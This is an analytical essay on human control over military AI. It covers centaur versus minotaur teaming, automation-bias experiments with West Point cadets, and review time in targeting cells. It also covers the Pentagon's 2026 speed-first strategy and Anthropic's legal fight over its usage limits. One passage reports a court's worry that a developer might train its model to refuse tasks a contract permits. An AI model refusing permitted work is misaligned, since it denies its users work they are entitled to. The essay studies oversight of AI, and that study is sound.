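Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, described a more reassuring future. He coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which humans direct machines, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. One of his models was the American C-RAM, a computer-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can engage targets without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre expected such teams to outperform people or machines alone in most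 roles, with machines contributing speed and precision and people handling unexpected situations and moral judgment.

Two philosophers turned this image upside down. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predicted that many future teams would resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. AI would direct, and humans would do the physical work. Their argument has five main steps:

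1. AI already performs many of the mental tasks of warfare, such as combining sensor data and ranking targets, better than robots perform the physical ones.
2. AI is improving faster than robotics, so this gap will last for the foreseeable future.
3. It is therefore easier to replace the people who plan and decide than those who carry, load, repair and search.
4. As fighting speeds up, people have less time to decide, which gives armed forces another reason to hand decisions to AI.
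5. Teams under AI direction will beat teams under human direction in important kinds of fighting, so competition will push armed forces to adopt them.

Sparrow and Henschke supported the first three steps with civilian examples. Workers in Amazon's warehouses follow instructions on handheld devices about what to collect and where to find it. The software assigns goods to locations that will save collection time, so workers could not find them without it. Long-haul truckers increasingly follow routes that algorithms assign, while sensors report on their driving.

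They thought that military planners had overlooked this pattern because the best-known successes of unmanned systems were in the air, where there are few obstacles and nothing to pick up. On land, robots struggle with mud, forests and stairs, and armies need people to clear buildings and haul ammunition. Ships need people to load weapons and service engines, but software can already help plan a ship's route, control its air defences and rank its targets.

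Scharre argued that machines would struggle with the context on which lawful targeting depends. Sparrow and Henschke replied that the setting sometimes makes the decision easy, since every enemy submarine or tank in an area may be a legitimate target. Their argument is more convincing for submarines than for tanks, whose crews can surrender, and it is little help in a city, where a truck may carry rockets or furniture.

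The second step could also become outdated. If robots learned to do the physical work, people might leave the battlefield instead of serving under machines. But Sparrow and Henschke thought the software that would help a robot cope with rough terrain might also make AI better at command.

Their most important claim is that a machine's advice can turn into orders. They discussed a US Army headset that shows tactical data to infantry soldiers. The Army was exploring the use of AI in the headset to detect targets and assist with planning. Such software officially only advises, but if it has usually been right, and draws on drones and sensors the soldier cannot see, a soldier who ignores it may endanger the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke predicted that its advice would eventually have the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". The soldiers' nominal approval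 would then have given way to direct command by the software, without anyone changing the rules.

They suspected that this had already happened with C-RAM, Scharre's own example, because its operators are unlikely to contradict the machine. They gave no data on how often operators contradict it. Even a low refusal rate would not show that operators had become subordinate, since they might approve nearly every engagement because nearly every one is correct.

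Sparrow and Henschke acknowledged that the contrast is "overdrawn". Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where an observer draws its boundary. If software gives an infantry squad all its directions while a human colonel decides what the software should try to achieve, the colonel commands a centaur but the soldiers are part of a minotaur.

### What would be wrong with taking orders from a machine?

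Some moral arguments favour machine command. It might prevent friendly fire, and it might protect soldiers by finding threats sooner. A country fighting for a just cause also has strong reasons to field the most effective force it can. Sparrow and Henschke took these arguments seriously and did not conclude that armed forces should resist minotaur warfare.

They also considered the objection that an AI commander might waste soldiers' lives, for instance by sending infantry ahead to clear the way for a valuable robot. They saw this mainly as a doubt about the AI's competence, which good results could answer. Other objections they considered would remain even if the AI won every battle with few losses.

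Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat others merely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier the respect this requires. A second objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they are subject to someone else's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary in this sense, because a machine cannot give reasons or respond to them.

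Sparrow and Henschke noted an awkward reply to both objections. Human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes and order them into danger without explanation, and soldiers arguably consent to this when they enlist. The philosophers concluded that command by machines does not look very different ethically from command in general.

That conclusion gives too little weight to what happens after an order. A lieutenant who receives a bad order can tell the captain that there is a school beside the target. The captain can reconsider, and if he doesn't, he can later stand trial. Software may accept a correction, but it cannot stand trial. Soldiers who consented to serve under officers also did not necessarily consent to serve under software. The difference is smaller for an artillery crew, which may receive only coordinates whether the order comes from an officer or from software.

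The two philosophers also felt, though they did not claim to have proved it, that putting a machine in command expresses the idea that machines matter more than people. They pointed out a difficulty for anyone who rejects machine command but accepts autonomous weapons. If it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, it is hard to see why it would be right to let machines kill them.

### Scharre's reply

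Scharre responded in the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast discussion with Sparrow. He called the minotaur a good concern to raise and accepted much of the reasoning behind it. He also gave evidence against his own centaur metaphor, which came from chess, where teams of humans and computers were for a time better than either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner only hinders them. The former champion Garry Kasparov now describes the human role as that of a shepherd, who chooses which program to use for which job.

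Scharre disagreed about how inevitable the outcome was. He argued that societies choose how to use a technology, citing facial recognition, which China and the United States use very differently. He thought some tasks may belong to humans even if machines can do them, especially decisions about the use of force, which he considered the essence of the military profession. Many officers he had met were reluctant to give up such tasks.

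He also observed that armed forces had been slow to adopt AI. Although a defence secretary had called AI his top priority, it received about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. His point was fair in 2023 but is weaker now that Maven has more than 100,000 users.

Sparrow doubted that societies would have much choice in wartime. If an enemy put AI in command and started winning, objections about dignity would be hard to sustain. He expected soldiers to quickly adopt anything that improved their chances of survival, and said it would be "a brave human being that overrides the machine". He also warned about de-skilling. A country that planned to bring back its human generals if it began losing under AI command might find that those generals had never learned to fight a real war.

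The disagreement depends largely on whether an armed force can safely hold back from giving machines control. The pressure Sparrow describes is strongest in fights that last seconds, such as missile defence. It is weaker when a headquarters has hours to decide whether to bomb a building, because a faster decision may bring little advantage. Sparrow would rule out letting a machine decide when to start a war. Scharre's argument that armed forces have a choice is most plausible where they can tolerate delay, and a force that gave up control there would be doing so largely for convenience.

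### Who shapes the decision?

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI increasingly determines which data count, which patterns get priority and which options commanders see. Both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, and they wrote as the department was preparing to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified networks. In their view, this integration redistributes decision-making authority, even if commanders keep their formal powers.

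For example, a general might use a planning tool that offers three ways to strike a bridge but leaves out the option of waiting until refugees have crossed. An audit would still show that a human made the final choice.

Human staffs have always filtered information too, but a general can ask a staff officer why an option is missing, and several officers may disagree. If every headquarters uses the same model, all of them may overlook the same option. Annett and Giordano offer an argument but no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens. They want military doctrine to specify where and how AI informs or speeds up command decisions, and they want officers to learn to recognise advice that conflicts with their mission, rules or ethical duties.

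The political theorist Elke Schwarz has raised a related concern about moral agency, the capacity to recognise a moral choice and act on one's own judgment. She argues that people who work within AI-driven systems adapt to the systems' speed and logic, which leaves them less room for moral deliberation even when they formally make the decision. An officer who sees a queue of scored targets may come to check only whether each score is high enough. If Schwarz is right, a human approval step will not by itself protect moral judgment, because working within the system may change how the person thinks.

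Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, considers much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced. Artillery, bombers and missiles had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. Like a rifle, an algorithm has no intentions, so intent remains with the people who authorise its use. Filler argues that a commander who treats an algorithm's recommendation as binding has surrendered responsibility rather than lost it to the technology, and he compares this to firing on an unverified report. US Navy rules likewise hold a captain responsible for a collision that occurs while she is asleep.

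Filler still fears that layers of calculation will act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a strike was technically authorised rather than their own choice. He thinks that requiring a human in the loop is meaningless if the human only performs a procedure. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise argues that the main danger lies in people who delegate too much, not in the technology itself.

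Filler proposes exercising control earlier, through testing, limits on where and how a system may operate, and clear authorisation. He says commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. This demanding standard would prevent many merely nominal approvals if armed forces enforced it.

His argument, like the CCW principles that Moyes criticised, is a better account of who should answer for a decision than of who controls it. The sleeping captain trained the watch and could have set different rules, but a lieutenant who joins a targeting cell mid-war did not choose the software or the pace of the work.

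### Experiments on deference

Experiments can partly show whether people defer to machines too readily. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice they could accept or ignore. The researchers found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make some soldiers overconfident in it.

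In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants identified ten aircraft from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested. They measured automation bias using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

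| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Stayed with their own answer when AI advice was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimates in the last row give a better sense of the risk because they cover only rounds with wrong advice, while the percentages above them are shares of all the analysed rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The estimates also adjust for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

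Kahn and colleagues treat staying with one's own answer despite correct advice as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. They conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion needs caution because the 516 rounds are roughly the number expected if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet had already chosen the answer the AI then gave. A cadet who kept an answer the AI agreed with was not showing aversion.

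The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the source had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested, but in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is encouraging, since officers should rely on a tool according to what they know of its performance.

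But the experiment does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI had become much more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he thought it showed what further training could achieve.

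The task was also much easier than most targeting. Participants could check the advice by comparing shapes, whereas an officer may have no independent way to find out who is inside a building. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them more confident in their own judgment, so a tool that displays its recommendation first might produce more deference. And the experiment could not measure failures to act when the AI gives no warning.

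Surveys of serving officers have mostly been about trust. In an experiment reported in *Trust but verify*, which the Modern War Institute at West Point also published, Lushenko (2024) varied nine features of hypothetical AI systems, including their use and oversight. Service members' willingness to work with AI depended on its technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how it was regulated. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes another of his experiments, from October 2023, on trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges.

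Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. An officer might do so because superiors expect it or because refusing seems riskier. Training that corrects excessive trust would not help in these cases.

More reliable technology may make deference worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, an officer who reviews 100 a day will see a mistake about once every ten days, which makes it difficult to stay alert for mistakes.

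### Accidents and wartime reports

Accidents show what can happen under real pressure, although unlike experiments they cannot isolate one cause. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, including an error by an automated aid and an established practice of favouring the automated settings. The crews' deference was therefore partly the organisation's choice, and telling operators to be more sceptical would have addressed only part of the problem.

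People can also go wrong by rejecting the machine. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Armed forces therefore need officers who can tell when to reject a machine's output, and a general habit of rejecting it would not help.

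The evidence from Gaza is more contested. Kahn and colleagues report that Israel used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports alleged that operators had only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions, but Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute how Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

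If that correction is right, the commanders are more responsible, but the recommendations are no more accurate. Suppose a system's percentage scores match how often it is right. A commander who accepts 1,000 names scored at 70% should then expect about 300 to be wrong, compared with 100 at 90%. Operators who follow the lower threshold may show no automation bias, because they are doing what their superiors decided, but they may still have little real power to refuse.

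Reporting on the 2026 war against Iran mainly concerns speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven extensively. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. This does not show whether officers merely confirmed what Maven recommended. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how long each review took, how many recommendations officers rejected and how many of the approved ones were wrong.

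There is some evidence that the conditions for institutional dependence exist. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. If the software failed, 20 people could not do the old cell's work by hand. The Corps could stop using Maven only if it fought much more slowly or had trained people elsewhere to call on.

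### How much time is enough?

A hypothetical targeting cell shows how speed can turn review into nominal approval. Ten officers are always on duty, share the recommendations equally and take no breaks.

| Recommendations | Officer time available | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 14,400 minutes a day | 14.4 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 600 minutes an hour | 36 seconds |

In 14 minutes, an officer could look at recent images, check a list of protected sites and ask a colleague about anything doubtful, but in 36 seconds the officer could only read a summary and perhaps glance at one picture. At the higher rate, which an agency director gave for Maven, the cell would need 240 officers on duty instead of ten to give each recommendation 14.4 minutes.

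Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong. The officers catch 80% of the mistakes when they have 14 minutes for each recommendation, but only 30% when they have 36 seconds. When the number of recommendations rises 24-fold, the number of wrong targets they approve rises 84-fold, from 20 a day to 1,680.

Defenders of the faster rate could reply that the officers need not divide their time equally. They might spend ten seconds on each of 900 easy cases, such as tanks in open desert, which would leave four and a half minutes for each of the other 100. This would help if the 900 cases really are easy. But if the software decides which are easy, the officers will look closely only at the cases it rates as hard, and they may miss its mistakes in the others.

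Under the Pentagon's "responsible" principle, the ten officers would remain responsible at both rates. They can act on that responsibility at the slower rate, but at the faster one it mostly determines whom investigators will question afterwards. Any real control lies with the people who set the pace, the staffing and the acceptable level of error. The principle should apply to them first if it is to do more than assign blame.

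### Ways to restore control

The most direct remedy is to cap the pace of review. If a commander required at least ten minutes for each recommendation, the ten officers could review no more than 60 an hour, and the other 940 would expire without a strike. The cap should limit approvals, not just slow the display, because officers with a growing backlog might start to rush. The software's ranking would still influence which 60 they saw, so the cell should choose some cases at random.

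A cap suits planned attacks on buildings and other targets that will still be there in an hour, but not missile defence, where Filler's approach of setting limits beforehand makes more sense.

Officers also need to be able to refuse recommendations in practice. If nobody approves a recommendation in time, the default should be not to strike. Officers should be able to reject a recommendation because they lack information, without having to prove it wrong. Superiors should expect some rejections and investigate long runs without any, because officers who reject none of 10,000 recommendations have stopped checking them unless the software is extraordinarily good.

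Independent checks can show which explanation is right. A separate team could plant 20 known errors among the day's recommendations and block them from reaching a weapon. If the officers caught 18, their review would be working. If they caught three, the cell would have to slow down, retrain or stop describing the process as human control. The team should also review a random sample of real recommendations for much longer, because planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake the team thought of.

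Kahn and colleagues note that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to question outputs and verify them independently. A headquarters could do this by having officers record their own view of the evidence before they see the software's score, much as the cadets did. This takes longer, so it would work best with a cap.

Finally, staff need regular practice without the system. Suppose a cell that handles 1,000 targets a day with software can properly assess only 15 without it. Commanders would learn from the exercise how dependent they had become and which skills they had lost. They might decide to train more analysts, or to accept that a shutdown would force them to fight much more slowly. Extra analysts are expensive to keep when the software works well, and they would probably be the first to go in an efficiency drive. Without them, a commander who learned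 during a war that the system was faulty might have the authority to switch it off but no one able to take over its work.

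## Have voluntary principles held under pressure?

Governments and companies have often set aside voluntary principles for military AI when those principles conflicted with their other interests. The Pentagon has put speed ahead of its own principles without formally cancelling them, Google has dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and far fewer states endorsed the latest REAIM text than the previous one. The AI company Anthropic kept two limits and lost military business as a result, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. The rules that have lasted best so far are mostly detailed policies that officials must follow until someone changes them.

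A government can abandon a principle without breaking it. Suppose a defence ministry promises to test every targeting tool for six months. If it fields one after six weeks, it has broken its promise. If the minister first shortens the testing period to six weeks, the ministry has lawfully withdrawn the promise, though civilians are no safer. The ministry could also leave the promise on its website but stop checking whether anyone keeps it, which would be hardest for outsiders to detect.

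### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026) set out its current approach in a six-page AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wanted an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

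Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment or say how much misalignment would be too dangerous. The term usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its developers and users intend, so poor alignment is one way an armed force could lose control of a system.

The Department has reasons to move quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that it historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano. Delay can also get American soldiers killed if an enemy's better software finds them first. But how much speed is justified depends on what a system does, which is why the Defense Innovation Board had wanted the Pentagon to classify uses of AI by risk, whereas Hegseth's sentence applies equally to all uses.

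He backed the policy with specific orders:

- Suppliers' latest models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases.
- Officials should eliminate "blockers" that slow experimentation and fielding, including in security authorisation, contracting, and test and evaluation.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
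- CDAO, the Department's AI office, should measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions.

The third order matters most for the ethical principles. No statute imposes them, so the board could apparently waive their requirements for a project. The metrics also reward haste. "Mission impact" could include mistakes, but Hegseth did not ask for counts of errors or civilian harm. A manager who spends three extra months on tests will look slow, and the monthly figures may never show what the tests prevented.

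Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. Testers need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and automated tests could complete these in a month. But if a person had to spend ten minutes judging each result, about 21 people would have to work eight hours a day for the whole month, and the supplier might then release another model.

### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

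Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX in Texas on 12 January. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he declared that the days of "equitable AI" were over and that, for the Department, responsible AI would now mean truthful AI used securely and within the law.

In a matching passage of the strategy, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 90 days to create benchmarks for model objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

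The 2020 principle of responsibility was about people's judgment and care, while Hegseth's definition is mainly about the software and compliance with the law. Two commanders might both use a truthful model lawfully, but one might check its advice for an hour before acting and the other only glance at it. The 2020 principle gives a reason to question the second commander that Hegseth's definition alone does not.

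His rejection of "equitable AI" may change less than it seems to. The Pentagon's equity principle was about unintended bias, which an objective model should avoid too. But objectivity is hard to test when a question has no agreed answer. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes Mark Dalton, who works at the free-market think tank, asking what objectivity would mean "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

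### Did the Pentagon rescind its principles?

Hegseth did not mention the 2020 principles in the strategy, so he neither rescinded nor replaced them there. But he ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which gives the office a reason to rewrite the principles. It is unclear whether CDAO has done so.

Other departmental rules depended on the principles. As of July 2025, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19*, an instruction on public affairs, still required staff to use AI consistently with the 2020 memorandum and its later implementation plan. To remove the principles completely, officials would have to find and amend instructions like this one.

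Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) correctly observed that the strategy omits any mention of ethical use, and criticised it for this. The article also took the "any lawful use" clause to mean that military AI need only meet the ordinary legal standard for force. But the clause concerns what a supplier may forbid, and it does not release the Pentagon's own personnel from Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The article calls the American standard "meaningful human control", but the directive requires appropriate human judgment. The article is right that Hegseth left the standard in place without explaining how it fits with the new strategy, and that different commanders might draw different conclusions.

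The principles formally remained in place in January 2026 and were not clearly broken, but Hegseth gave orders that conflict with their spirit, especially on reliability. If the Barrier Removal Board waives a test for one project, that is closer to a lawful withdrawal than a breach, because the defence secretary has authority over the policy and gave the board its power. A team that skips the test without a waiver breaks the principle, but outsiders will rarely learn whether a waiver was given.

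### The offices that check AI

A principle also weakens when the people who apply it leave. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, to cut its staff from 94 to about 45. He said this would remove duplication and save money. The armed services still run most trials themselves, but the office independently reviews their plans and results, and it now has fewer people to do this for a growing number of AI systems.

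CDAO survived, but its emphasis changed. In 2025 it still said publicly that its work included writing policy, tools and training to put responsible AI into practice. In the January strategy, Hegseth told it to act as a "Wartime CDAO", rank projects by speed and impact, and report on them every month to Michael and the deputy secretary. An office can both promote AI and check it, but when the two tasks conflict, CDAO's staff have a monthly deadline only for promoting it. The number of people at CDAO who still work on responsible AI is not publicly known.

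### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a supplier's principles. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed some offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

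In autumn 2025, before Hegseth signed his strategy, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the company had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy data on where people shop, travel and worship, and use AI to combine millions of such records into profiles that no team of analysts could have compiled. Anthropic also said that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose.

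The Pentagon replied that the law already sets the limits and that no supplier should have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

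President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

Anthropic's reliability argument closely resembles the Pentagon's own principle that AI should have well-defined uses and pass tests for them. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that the armed forces can test Claude themselves and decline to use it where it fails. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on thorough testing, and the Pentagon was treating parts of the testing process as obstacles at the time.

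The limits were weaker in practice than the argument over them suggests. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. If an officer had used the model to help an autonomous weapon choose its targets, the company might never have found out.

### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had used two separate statutes to designate Anthropic, so two courts heard the company's challenges.

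In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the first statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum from Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, but the government later abandoned that claim. Lin also thought the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. She cancelled the first designation and made an earlier temporary order against the government permanent, according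 to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and she did not rule that it must accept Anthropic's limits. She also left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are protected speech, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, an article carried by Homeland Security Newswire.

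The case under the second statute went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In an *Order* of 8 April 2026, the court refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. On 25 September the judges upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon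 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin examined the government's motives and whether Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered. The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned with how Anthropic might build restrictions into Claude. A company that can't access a delivered model can still train the next one to refuse more requests. This risk grows if the Pentagon insists on switching to each new model within 30 days of its release. But every AI developer, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms, can change how its next model behaves, so the risk alone does not explain why only Anthropic received the label.

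Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had apparently not decided by early December.

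The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for Department work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 1 December, Amazon's US government cloud began offering Anthropic's cybersecurity model to approved public-sector teams, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

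Michael defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November. He said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in its terms that "you can't use our software for battlefield management applications", in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This restriction is much broader than the two limits in the California court's account. If Michael was referring to other terms, he did not identify them.

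Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could bear the loss because it had raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A small drone-software firm that earned 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon would probably have had to give in or close.

### What other developers accepted

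OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's action against Anthropic, and soon published some of the terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept its own safety software in place and restricted the models to cloud servers.

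On paper, OpenAI's terms address the same two dangers as Anthropic's, but their limit on weapons depends on what the government already requires. OpenAI maintained that the contract fixed current laws and policies as the standard, so later changes to them could not weaken it. Even if that is right, Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. An autonomous weapon that passed the directive's reviews could therefore be allowed under OpenAI's terms but forbidden under Anthropic's.

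Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic's refusal thus kept Claude out of some uses but did little to limit what the armed forces could do. A supplier's principle constrains a buyer only if rivals adopt it too or cannot offer a comparable product.

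Google's change of policy shows how easily a company can withdraw a pledge. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika defended the new principles, writing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Google did not break its pledge by openly withdrawing it, and the employees whose protests had led to the pledge in 2018 had no contract obliging the company to keep it.

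### How many states still endorse the texts?

International texts lost support in 2026. The table shows approximately how many states supported each summit text at or soon after the summit. For the Political Declaration, which states can join at any time, the count is from late 2024.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
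| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM outcome document, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Support for the REAIM texts fell by about 40% between Seoul and A Coruña, though Britain, France, Germany and South Korea still signed. According to Reuters, some delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint texts. Some of the states that did not sign may therefore have objected to the timing more than the content, and others could join later.

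The American refusal to sign matters more than the total. When the United States endorsed the Political Declaration, officials presented it as building on the Pentagon's own ethical principles, according to an announcement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. The same government would struggle to persuade others to adopt these commitments while telling its own forces that speed matters more. But declining to sign a new text does not withdraw an earlier endorsement or break a promise.

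China's record also shows that a signature may reveal little. China endorsed the general text at The Hague but declined the more detailed one in Seoul, although its own earlier papers had called for human control of weapons. Nobody checks whether the states that signed behave differently from those that did not.

### What survived the change of policy

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security is evidence that Washington has not abandoned control altogether. It requires fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and to preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These terms overlap considerably with "reliable" and "governable". "Steerable" arguably goes further, because a steerable system must respond to correction, not just have an off switch.

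The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's policy on the subject, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). This withdrawal is clearly lawful, because one president may replace another's instructions.

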